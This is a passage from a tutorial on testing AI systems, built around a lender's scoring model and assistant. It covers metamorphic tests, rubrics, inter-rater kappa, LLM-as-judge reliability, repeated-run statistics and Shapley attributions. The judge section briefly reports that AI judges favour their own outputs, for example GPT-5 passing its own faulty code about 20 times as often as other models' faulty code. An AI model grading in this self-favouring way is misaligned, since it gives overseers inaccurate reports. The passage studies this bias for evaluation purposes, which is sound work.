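- A vehicle that a laser sensor's model detects should also appear in the camera model's output.

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. For each one, Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms and found that the model's output was wrong in 88% to 100% of them. Some of the errors were among the model's most confident outputs, so the low-confidence detectors from the previous section would have missed them.

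These percentages are high, but they don't show how many errors the assertions missed. They also depend on how often the model is wrong. The television material in the study came from segments already known to be problematic, and the video detector had been trained on still images. Suppose an assertion catches a fifth of all errors and raises 10 false alarms in 10,000 frames. If the model makes 500 errors in those frames, 100 of the 110 alarms are real. If a better model makes only 50 errors, 10 of the 20 alarms are real.

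### Metamorphic relations

The assertion about vanishing cars works because neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene. In metamorphic testing, the tester creates related inputs on purpose. The rule that links their outputs is called a *metamorphic relation*. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu and illustrates it with the square function. Someone who doesn't know the square of 17.3 still knows it must equal the square of −17.3.

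Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a relation for a system *f* and two or more inputs as

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

If the input relation *R*ᵢ holds, the output relation *R*ₒ must also hold, or the test fails. If *R*ᵢ does not hold, the test is invalid, whatever the outputs are.

For the lender, *x*₁ and *x*₂ could describe the same applicant, except that *x*₂ has a higher debt-to-income ratio. The output relation is *f*(*x*₂) ≥ *f*(*x*₁), because more debt must not lower the predicted risk. Suppose an applicant earns 38,000 euros a year, has a ratio of 40% and gets a score of 0.12. The tester raises the ratio to 45% and leaves everything else unchanged, so the applicant's yearly debt payments rise from 15,200 to 17,100 euros. The model returns 0.10, so the test fails. The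 tester still doesn't know whether 0.12 was too high or 0.10 too low, but the two scores can't both be reasonable.

The tester has to be careful about what "everything else unchanged" means. If she raises a person's income from 38,000 to 47,500 euros and leaves the ratio of debt payments to income at 25%, she also raises the debt payments from 9,500 to 11,875 euros. To describe the same person after a pay rise, she has to lower the ratio to 20%.

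A rule of this kind is called a *monotonicity* rule. Banks use similar rules, and *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* gives the example that the probability of default should rise with the number of overdue payments. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) distinguishes two versions. The lender needs the *weak* version, in which all other inputs stay the same. In the *strong* version, the other inputs may differ in any way, so a person with a ratio of 45% could never score lower than a person with 40%, even if the first person earned ten times as much.

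Sharma and Wehrheim also show that a model can break the rule even when its training data follow it. In their example, the data cover five people, and those with longer contracts never get smaller loans. A decision tree can classify all five correctly and still predict a high loan for someone with an income of 30,000 dollars if the contract length is 9, but only a medium one if it is 10.

To find such cases, Sharma and Wehrheim train a simple decision tree to imitate the model. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then looks for two inputs that break the rule in the tree. If the pair also breaks the rule in the real model, the tester has found a violation; otherwise, the pair helps to train a more accurate tree. In experiments with 90 models, this approach could find violations more effectively than random test generation. The lender could use it without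 knowing how its scoring model works.

### Symmetry, continuity and invariance

*Symmetry* rules are useful when the order of two things shouldn't matter, or should matter in a predictable way. For example, the tester asks the assistant whether loan A costs less than loan B, then whether loan B costs less than loan A. If the costs differ, the answers must be opposite. This catches an assistant that favours the first loan mentioned, but not one that consistently names the more expensive loan as the cheaper one.

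*Continuity* rules limit how much an output may change after a tiny change in the input. The lender can reuse its limit from the search for hidden boundaries and fail any pair of applicants whose incomes differ by one euro but whose scores differ by at least five percentage points. This rule will miss errors that build up gradually over thousands of euros. Some jumps may be justified, for example at an age when many people retire.

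Under an *invariance* rule, an irrelevant change to the input must leave the output the same. For example, the tester can send the assistant the same question signed once by Anna and once by Aylin. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies, one of which found that small changes to demographic details caused up to a third of the relations to fail in systems that retrieve documents before answering. As in the boundary tests, the lender should compare outcomes such as "allowed" and "not allowed" rather than exact text.

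A model that returns 5% for every applicant passes the range, monotonicity, continuity and invariance rules. The lender therefore also needs rules that require the score to change when certain inputs change. It could require that raising an ordinary applicant's ratio from 25% to 95% increases the score by at least ten percentage points. A similar rule comparing 60% with 95% would also expose the model from the previous section that treated every ratio above 60% as 60%.

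Monotonicity rules need a tolerance as well, because a tree-based model may harmlessly lower a score from 0.120 to 0.119 for no good reason. The lender could ignore falls of up to half a percentage point. But if the score falls by 0.4 points at each step as the input rises from 40% to 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, every step passes even though the total fall is 1.6 points. The tester should also compare the scores at 40% and 60% directly.

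### When the rule is wrong

The rule about debt is probably sound between 40% and 45%, but less so between 0% and 5%. Some applicants without debts have never borrowed, while someone paying off a small loan has shown that she can repay. None of the five inputs records this history. The model may therefore have learned, correctly, that applicants with a ratio of 5% default less often than those with 0%. Enforcing the rule at the bottom of the range may make the predictions worse.

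Past loans can help to settle the question, but the lender has to interpret them carefully. Suppose borrowers with a ratio of 70% defaulted less often than those with 50%. That doesn't prove the rule wrong, because the lender may have approved people with a ratio of 70% only if they had some other strength, such as a wealthy guarantor. A loan officer should decide where the rule applies before seeing the model's scores, and write down the reason.

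In language tasks, whether a rule is right can depend on the kind of output. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should leave the label "positive" unchanged. If the system instead rates sentiment on a scale, a higher rating for the second sentence is reasonable, and a rule requiring equal ratings would produce a false alarm. Cho and colleagues warn of the same problem with "great" and "superb".

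People can save time by having a language model propose rules. In one study that Zheng and colleagues describe, a language model found all 44 relations that experts had identified for a safety program in thermal engineering, plus 24 more. Other studies in their survey found many proposals that sounded plausible but were wrong.

*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such mistake. A language model wrote a test for software that reads YAML, a text format often used for settings. The test treated spaces at the end of a file as irrelevant, but in certain blocks of text they are part of the content, so it raised false alarms. The researchers had ChatGPT correct the test using examples of these alarms. This removed alarms like the examples, but others remained. The lender should try every proposed rule on a few inputs whose right answers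 it knows, including unusual ones, before running it on thousands.

### How well the rules work on language models

In the largest study of metamorphic relations for language models, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for language tasks and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a text, deciding whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment and naming the relation between two people or things.

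On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and judged about 60% of them to be real errors. (The paper also gives these figures as 967 and 62%.) If the lender ran 1,000 tests and got the same rates, about 180 would fail, of which 108 would be real errors and 72 false alarms. At five minutes per failure, an employee would need 15 hours to check them.

This calculation is only an illustration. The researchers sampled the same number of failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with many failures counted no more than one with few. The failure rates of individual relations also ranged from 0% to 80%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which presents the software behind the study, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

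Cho and colleagues single out three relations that produced many failures and few false alarms:

| Change to the input | Required effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Insert words that keep the meaning | The same answer |
| Swap two people or things in a one-way relation, such as employer and employee | The opposite relation |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capital letters | A stronger sentiment |

Inserting words worked well on several tasks, as did changing a text's capitalisation while expecting the same answer. The employer-and-employee test had the highest failure rate, 80%, but needs more caution. The researchers used it only for naming relations, a task in which several answers can be right, and they acknowledge that their comparison may have counted some right answers as failures.

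At the other extreme, the models almost never violated two relations. Under one of them, if statement A implies B and B implies C, the model must not claim that A contradicts C. The models passed nearly all of these tests, yet answered the original question wrongly in about 27% of them. A rule that forbids only a contradiction is too weak to catch such mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which weak relations miss failures and strong ones cause false alarms.

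The study also had correct answers for the original inputs, so it could compare the two ways of testing. In about 11% of all tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right. In these cases the answer to the changed input was probably wrong, and ordinary testing would never have produced that answer. In about 27%, the relation held although the original answer was wrong, which can happen when a model makes the same mistake on both inputs.

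### Setting the tolerance for text

Checking free-text answers automatically requires a way to tell whether two of them mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a small language model that rates the similarity of two texts. They started with a single limit of 0.6. After looking at preliminary results by hand, they chose a limit of 0.8 for answers that should be the same and 0.4 for answers that should differ. They picked these limits so that 75% of the real failures would still count as failures, and accepted missing the rest to reduce the number of false alarms.

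The program still often made mistakes when comparing answers. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because it treated "unknown" and a similar response as different answers. The lender can avoid many of these mistakes by making the assistant choose from a short list of outcomes, or by asking a person or a second language model to compare the answers.

The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. One test changed "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" to "apitpul" and still required the same answer. No similarity limit can correct a faulty change like this. For its own tests, the lender could allow only one wrong letter per word and have an employee read a sample of the changed questions before sending them.

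Repeating tests removes some chance failures, but it can also remove real ones. Cho and colleagues repeated each failed test nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten runs, while 62% failed at least six. Counting only the tests that failed every time would have kept 21% of the real failures but 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input. Such false alarms can recur because a misspelling that destroys a question's meaning, for example, does so in every run. Counting a test as failed if it fails at least six of ten runs would lose fewer real failures.

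Even a rule with many false alarms can show whether a system has become worse. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system, running them after every change and watching the failure rate. If the lender's 1,000 tests produce 180 failures before an update and 190 after, the difference could easily be chance. A rise to 250 would almost certainly reflect a real change, so the lender can stop the update before anyone sorts the real failures from the false ones.

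### Newer models and tighter rules

The three models in the 2025 study are old, so its 18% does not estimate how often a current assistant would fail. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using relations that follow from formal logic. They took reasoning puzzles that also exist as logical formulas, rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning and translated them back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A model must draw the same conclusion from both versions.

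All six models gave different answers on a substantial share of pairs, from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced meaningful words with symbols such as P and Q, the answer changed in 33% of cases, compared with 16% when they changed the set of premises, for example by reordering or repeating them. The puzzles and relations differ from those in the 2025 study, so these results don't show that newer models are less consistent than GPT-4.

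Zhou and colleagues report that only five of 360 sampled failures, about 1.4%, were false alarms. This is far below the roughly 40% in the earlier study, as one would expect from logically proven rules. But the check was less thorough, because people examined only the 54 cases in which GPT-5.4 had flagged that the translation might have changed the meaning. Any faulty translation that GPT-5.4 missed was counted as a real failure.

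Logical relations don't catch repeated mistakes either. GPT-5.2 answered both versions wrong in 16.4% of the pairs without breaking the relation. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that a model will pass if it confidently repeats the same false claim however the question is worded.

When an assistant acts as well as answers, a program can check the result of the action. Zheng and colleagues describe tests for software agents, which carry out tasks by using other programs. The tests compare the state of the system after two equivalent requests. For example, a lender's database should contain the same payment date whether a borrower writes "Move my payment to the 15th" or "Please take the money on the 15th from now on". The tester can ignore the wording of the replies and needs no similarity limit.

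### Comparing with a simpler model

A *reference model* gives the tester a rough expected value when no relation covers an input. Comparing the system's output with this value is a form of the back-to-back testing in ISO's guideline. The lender could use a formula that adds points for debts, subtracts them for income and years in the job, and converts the total into a probability. If the formula gives an applicant 40% and the scoring model gives her 2%, someone should look at the case.

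The lender should compare the *odds* of default, the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, rather than subtract one probability from the other. Both 1% and 4% and 40% and 43% are three percentage points apart, but an applicant with a 4% risk is four times as likely to default as one with a 1% risk. The odds differ by a factor of about 4.1 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

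To set the tolerance, the tester can score 2,000 ordinary applications with both models and choose the factor that only 1% of them exceed, for instance 3, which gives 20 alarms. If 15% of applicants over 70 with high debts exceed the same factor, that group deserves attention. The higher rate doesn't yet establish an error, because the lender bought the complex model in the hope that it would predict more accurately than the formula.

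Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. When a laser sensor and a camera disagree about a car, at least one of them is wrong. Kang and colleagues confirmed a model error in 98% of the alarms they checked. When two models disagree about a default probability, both estimates may be reasonable or both may be far off. At extreme values, the formula is often the less reliable model. It might give the 19-year-old footballer almost no risk because it deducts points for every additional euro of income.

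The two models may also share mistakes if they learned from the same loans. The lender can make the formula more independent by having experienced loan officers set its points instead, but both models would still accept the farmer.

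## Judging free-form answers with experts and AI models

The lender's assistant writes many answers that no rule or simple formula can check. Suppose a borrower owes 250 euros a month. She paid 750 euros extra in January, but missed the April and May payments and paid only 100 euros in June. She will be on unpaid leave in July and asks whether she can skip July's payment, since she paid ahead in January.

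Under her contract, extra payments reduce the debt but don't replace later instalments, so she is 250 + 250 + 150 = 650 euros behind. Skipping July would raise this to 900 euros, and the lender may cancel the loan once more than 750 euros is overdue. A program can check these figures, but someone has to judge whether the advice as a whole would help or harm her.

### Writing a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of grading criteria that the tester writes before seeing any answers. For this question, a loan officer might write the following one and require 7 out of 10 points to pass:

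| Type | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Must appear | A. She is 650 euros behind, because the January payment didn't cover later instalments | 4 |
| Must appear | B. If she skips July, the lender may cancel the loan | 3 |
| Must appear | C. She should ask for a payment break before the July payment is due | 3 |
| Must not appear | D. Advice to borrow elsewhere to catch up | −3 |
| Permitted refusal | E. The assistant may decline to predict whether the lender will agree to a break | 0 |
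| Fails the answer outright | F. Permission to skip July, or an invented rule of the lender | Fail |

Suppose the assistant replies: "You are 650 euros behind, because your January payment reduced your debt but did not cover later instalments. Skipping July would raise this to 900 euros. Please ask us for a payment break before the July payment is due. We always grant one to customers on unpaid leave."

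The answer gets 4 points for A and 3 for C. It gets none for B, because it gives the new total without warning her that the lender could cancel the loan. Its 7 points reach the pass mark, but it fails because its last sentence contains a made-up rule. The assistant could have declined to predict the lender's decision without losing any points.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade written legal answers, takes two more requirements from German examination law. Graders must not mark a defensible solution as wrong or count the same error twice. For example, the assistant might advise the borrower to pay at least 150 euros in July, which would keep the overdue amount at 750 euros. This is a sensible alternative to C that the loan officer didn't think of, so she should accept it, add it to the rubric and regrade the earlier answers. If the assistant miscalculates the overdue amount as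 600 euros and therefore gives 850 for July, it should lose the points for A but can still earn those for B.

Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, and an independent expert then reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. A language model can write a first draft, but it will probably leave things out. The drafts in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) matched between 40.7% and 80.8% of the experts' criteria, depending on the set of finance questions. The lowest figure is partly due to the experts' rubrics for that set, which listed many facts the questions hadn't asked for.

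### Two experts and their agreement

A single expert's grade depends heavily on who the expert is. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts without a point scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one.

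The lender should therefore have at least two loan officers grade each answer *blind*, meaning that neither knows which version of the assistant wrote it or what grade the other gave. Graders who have seen a colleague's grade tend to move towards it, which makes them appear to agree more than they do.

Suppose two officers grade 100 answers:

| | Officer 2 passes it | Officer 2 fails it |
|---|---|---|
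| Officer 1 passes it | 80 | 7 |
| Officer 1 fails it | 5 | 8 |

They agree on 88 answers, but two people who pass most answers will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Officer 1 passes 87% of the answers and officer 2 passes 85%. If they had passed answers at random at these rates, they would have agreed in 0.87 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.15 = 75.9% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.759) ÷ (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.50, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By a convention that *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", so the two officers fall short of that.

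The officers should then write down their reasons for the 12 disputed grades and discuss them, and a third officer can decide any they still disagree on. The lender should calculate kappa from the original grades, because the discussion removes the disagreement that kappa is meant to measure.

Some disputes will reveal an unclear criterion. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded medical answers, and the difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left out emergency thresholds or limits on medication. The sample answer likewise mentions the 900 euros but not the limit of 750. If one officer thinks mentioning the 900 euros is enough of a warning, the rubric should specify whether the answer has to mention cancellation explicitly.

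### Language models as judges

Many developers use a language model to grade thousands of answers after every update. The model receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and judges whether the answer meets each criterion.

The rubric greatly affects how closely grades match those of experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between an AI judge's grades and those of finance experts was 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared its system of yes-or-no criteria for health advice with a method that gives an overall score based on general principles. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by kappa, was 0.787 for the yes-or-no criteria and 0.431 for the overall score.

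A judge can also do *pairwise* comparison, choosing the better of two answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubric scoring, using 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels of quality. The rank correlation between the lawyers' judgments and the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.908 for pairwise comparison and 0.150 for rubric scoring. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

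The high correlation for pairwise comparison comes from combining many judgments; individual lawyers preferred the better document only 66.9% of the time. The better documents were also longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length for 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. They note that this needn't be a bias, because careful legal work is often longer. The results also apply only to the rubrics they used, which may have missed what distinguished the three levels.

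The lender could use pairwise comparison to find out whether a new version of the assistant is better than the old one, but not to approve an answer, because the judge will choose one even when both are bad. For example, one version might tell the borrower to skip her July payment and the other might tell her to take out a second loan.

### Length, confidence and self-preference

AI judges differ in how much they favour long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured this on a scale where positive values mean a preference for the longer answer. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored close to zero and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for shorter answers. The lender can test its own judge by adding two polite sentences that contain no information to an answer and checking whether the grade rises.

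In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues at the bank Capital One measured how a confident or learned style affects judges' choices. They used pairs of answers to questions with a clear right answer. They had a language model either add invented citations to the wrong answers, or make the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant. The table shows how often three judges chose the right answer in tests of 500 pairs each.

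| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer has invented citations | Same citations, but with a warning to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance when the wrong answer had invented citations. A warning in the judge's instructions helped all three models, and worked better than asking them to review their own verdicts afterwards. In these reviews, the models typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, yet still called the original verdict unbiased. Instructions also changed the effect of assertive language in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), where making an answer sound more confident shifted verdicts by no more than 2 percentage points with one way of prompting the judge and by 8 to 14 points with another.

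AI judges also tend to favour answers that they or related models wrote. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied 12 judges, partly on programming tasks where software tests determine the correct verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models. It was still the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy can hide a strong bias. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

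Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it but did not remove it. The lender should at least choose a judge from a different family than its assistant, so it needs to ask the supplier which model the assistant uses.

### How often AI judges agree with experts

In medicine, AI judges often agree fairly closely with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement ranging from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten of the studies reported kappa, with a median of 0.78.

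Such figures are easier to interpret when the study also measured how well the experts agreed with each other. In BLUEX v2, two people and an AI judge applied 200 yes-or-no criteria to answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compared AI judges with experts on automatically written literature surveys. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts checked an AI judge's verdicts on legal advice and exam questions.

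| Study | Kappa between judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| BLUEX v2 | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |
| DeepSurvey | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| LexRubric | 0.59 | Not reported |

Nagl warns that many claims that AI models judge as well as humans rest on an unequal comparison. In one study of legal research, an AI judge agreed with the majority verdict of three lawyers slightly more than the lawyers agreed with each other. A majority verdict is less erratic than a single lawyer's, so it is easier to match.

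Agreement also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The judge in BLUEX v2 was mostly too lenient, and *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that most language models tend to call answers correct. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which had official answers to compare with, was too strict. It failed 15% of the answers that people considered correct and passed only about 3% of those they considered incorrect. A lender would prefer this kind of judge, since passing a wrong answer usually costs it more than failing a correct one.

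A good average can include poor results on particular criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a panel of three AI judges graded replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The panel's agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. The best single judge reached 0.75, so the panel did not improve on it.

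Evidence on hard or unusual cases is scarcer and less encouraging. Nagl reports a study of Korean bar-exam questions in which the correlation between an AI judge's scores and lawyers' scores was 0.8 overall but 0.7 on hard items. In a Thai study, three examiners disagreed about how to interpret an unclear grading rule. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched or nearly matched the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible.

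Adding more AI judges won't necessarily help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people. On questions about everyday culture, the judges' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other. On two rubrics that were more subjective, this fell to 58% and 66%.

### Fluent wrong answers

The borrower might also receive this reply: "Good news! Your January payment covered April, May and June, and with the 100 euros you paid in June you are already ahead. You can relax about July." The reply is friendly, clear and arithmetically consistent, and someone who doesn't know the contract would probably approve it.

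In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment in a fictional case. GPT-4o graded the judgments using the official committee's criteria and, according to Nagl, the correct legal analysis as well. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

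Good style alone can't explain the gap, because only 10 of the 100 points were for language, clarity and style. A judgment that scored 85 must have received at least 75 of the 90 points for structure, law, facts and ruling. The study covers only three judgments and uses an older model, GPT-4o, as the judge, so a current model might do better. But GPT-4o had the criteria and still missed errors that were obvious to the committee.

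Before relying on a judge, the lender can test it for this weakness. A loan officer takes 50 good answers and inserts one serious error in each, such as the claim that the January payment covered later instalments. If the judge passes none of them, the zero-failure bound on its miss rate is about 6%, but only for errors like the inserted ones.

The judge should also be given the contract clause, the borrower's payment record and the overdue amount as calculated by a program, so that it can check the answer against them. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped reference answers for different ones and found that judges often ignored a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Unusual contracts could cause the same problem. A judge that has learned that paying ahead normally covers later instalments may pass the friendly reply even when it has been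 given the clause. It is therefore safer to let a program compare the figures and ask the judge only about the rest.

Nagl proposes that the judge quote the passage that earns each point, and that a program check whether the quotation appears in the answer. This stops the judge from giving points for claims that the answer doesn't contain, but it doesn't prove that the judge has understood the passage. For example, a judge could quote "let you skip July" from "We cannot let you skip July" and pass the check, even though the full sentence means the opposite.

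Judges can also fail good answers. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system correctly named the kind of dragon that nests by a fictional sea and quoted the source. The judge gave the answer a 1, the lowest score, while a human reviewer gave it a 4. According to the paper, language models are often overconfident, so a judge's confidence is weak evidence that its verdict is right. The lender should have officers read every answer that failed the quotation check or came close to the pass mark, as well as a random sample of all verdicts, including the confident ones.

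### Answers that vary between runs

Even a perfect verdict covers only one version of an answer, and the answer can change between runs. If the assistant wrongly lets the borrower skip the July payment in 30% of runs, it has a 70% chance of passing a single test. After one pass, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is 95%, so the pass rules out very little.

The lender should therefore decide on a required pass rate before testing. If it wants to be 95% confident that the assistant answers the July question acceptably at least 95% of the time, it needs 59 runs without a failure. If it allows one failure, it needs 93 runs.

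For other results, the tester can calculate a confidence interval. With a pass rate *p* in *n* runs, the *Wilson interval* at 95% confidence is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 18 passes in 20 runs, this gives a range of 70% to 97%. For 180 passes in 200 runs, it gives 85% to 93%. The assistant passed 90% of the runs in both tests, but if the lender requires a pass rate of 80%, only the larger test supports the claim that the assistant meets it.

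These calculations apply to repeated runs of one question. Suppose the tester sends 20 different questions ten times each, and the assistant always passes 18 of them and always fails the other two. She again has 180 passes in 200 runs, but she has learned nothing from the repetitions about questions she didn't ask. The right interval for the assistant's performance on those questions is the one for 20 results, 70% to 97%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studies programming tasks, therefore recommends computing intervals by problem rather than pooling the runs, and starting with two or three runs per problem to see how much the results vary.

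The number of runs needed depends on the model. When Gemma 3 27B was tested on the science benchmark *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), the confidence interval for its accuracy was 14.1% wide with one run, 2.97% with three and about 1.09% with ten, and the researchers settled on ten.

A pass rate can also make an assistant sound more dependable than it is. *BC-Bench* (2026) reports *pass^k*, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* runs passed, the estimate for one task is

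C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If the assistant passes nine runs out of ten, the chance that three borrowers with the same question all get an acceptable answer is 84 ÷ 120 = 70%. *CausalDS* (2026) ran three models ten times on each of 45 data-analysis tasks. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, GPT-6 Astra's success hardly depended on repetition. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the chance that every run would succeed fell sharply as the number of runs grew.

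The judge may also vary between runs. To separate the two effects, the tester can have it grade the same 20 answers five times. If some grades change, the judge causes at least part of the variation she sees.

*Statement 26* of the *Australian Government AI technical standard* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) requires government agencies to define how they decide whether a test has passed. Because a single run may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary, it lists repeated runs, thresholds and minimum values as possible solutions. Where no complete specification of the right output exists, it suggests comparing the system with a reference, such as an earlier version or people doing the same work by hand. It also requires agencies to reduce bias in testing, for example by separating test data from development data and giving testers some independence from developers.

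The statement leaves the number of runs and the required pass rate to each agency. A lender that followed it could have loan officers answer the same 100 questions as the assistant, mix the two sets of answers and have other officers grade them blind. If the officers' answers pass only 92% of the time, whether the assistant meets a 99% requirement may depend more on the rubric than on the quality of its answers.

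## Checking the explanation behind an output

An AI system can give a reasonable output for a bad reason and then fail on the next unusual input. Suppose the lender once ran a telephone sales campaign, and its staff often left the "years in current job" field blank. The software stored each blank as 0. The campaign attracted many people in financial trouble, so the scoring model learned to associate 0 years in the job with very high risk.

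A 43-year-old who started his job last month applies for 25,000 euros. He earns 46,000 euros a year and already spends 70% of it on debts. The model returns a default probability of 31%. A loan officer would consider this reasonable, but it comes mainly from the 0 in the job field. A week later, a surgeon with no debts applies after moving to a new hospital, and the model returns 28%.

An ordinary test would have found the fault if the tester had thought to try the surgeon's case. By checking the explanation for the 43-year-old's score, she can find the fault even if she hasn't thought of that case.

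### Writing down the reasons in advance

A *feature attribution* explains a particular output by giving each input feature a share in it. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a rejected loan application, where a short time in the job might count most against the applicant and an income of 75,000 euros most in his favour.

The tester can check an attribution in four steps:

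1. A loan officer writes down which inputs should matter for this applicant, in which direction, and which should matter most.
2. The tester computes the attribution.
3. She compares it with what the officer wrote.
4. She sorts the case by whether the output and the explanation are each plausible.

The officer has to write down his expectations first because people can easily think of a reason for any result. If he saw that a large loan had lowered an applicant's risk, he might reason that only people with good security dare to ask for so much. If he had written them beforehand, he would probably have said that a larger loan raises the risk.

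The table shows his expectations for the 43-year-old and the attributions for two models, a sound one and one that has learned the shortcut from the telephone campaign.

| Input | Value | Expected effect on the score | Sound model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 70% | Raises it most | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Years in the current job | 0 | Raises it | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Loan amount | 25,000 euros | Raises it | +0.04 | +0.03 |
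| Yearly income | 46,000 euros | Lowers it slightly | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Age | 43 | Almost none | 0 | 0 |

Both models return 0.31, and every input moves the score in the expected direction in both. A tester can detect the shortcut only from the officer's note that debt should matter most.

### Working out the shares

The figures in the table are *Shapley values*, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Here the players are the five inputs, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a base rate, which is the model's average score for a reference group of applicants. With a base rate of 0.08, the method divides 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23 among the inputs.

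To calculate the shares, the tester creates mixed applicants who have some of the 43-year-old's values and take the rest from people in the reference group. For debt and job, the sound model gives these average scores:

| Values taken from the 43-year-old | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| Job only | 0.11 |
| Debt only | 0.20 |
| Debt and job | 0.29 |

If the tester adds his debt first, the score rises by 0.12. If she adds it after his job, it rises by 0.18, because high debts are more dangerous for someone in a new job. The average of the two is 0.15, which is the share of debt. His job adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.09 if it comes second, so its share is 0.06. Suppose that the loan always adds 0.04, the income always subtracts 0.02 and the age changes nothing, whichever values are already in place. The total is then

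0.08 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02 + 0 = 0.31.

In general, the share of an input *i* is the average of

*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)

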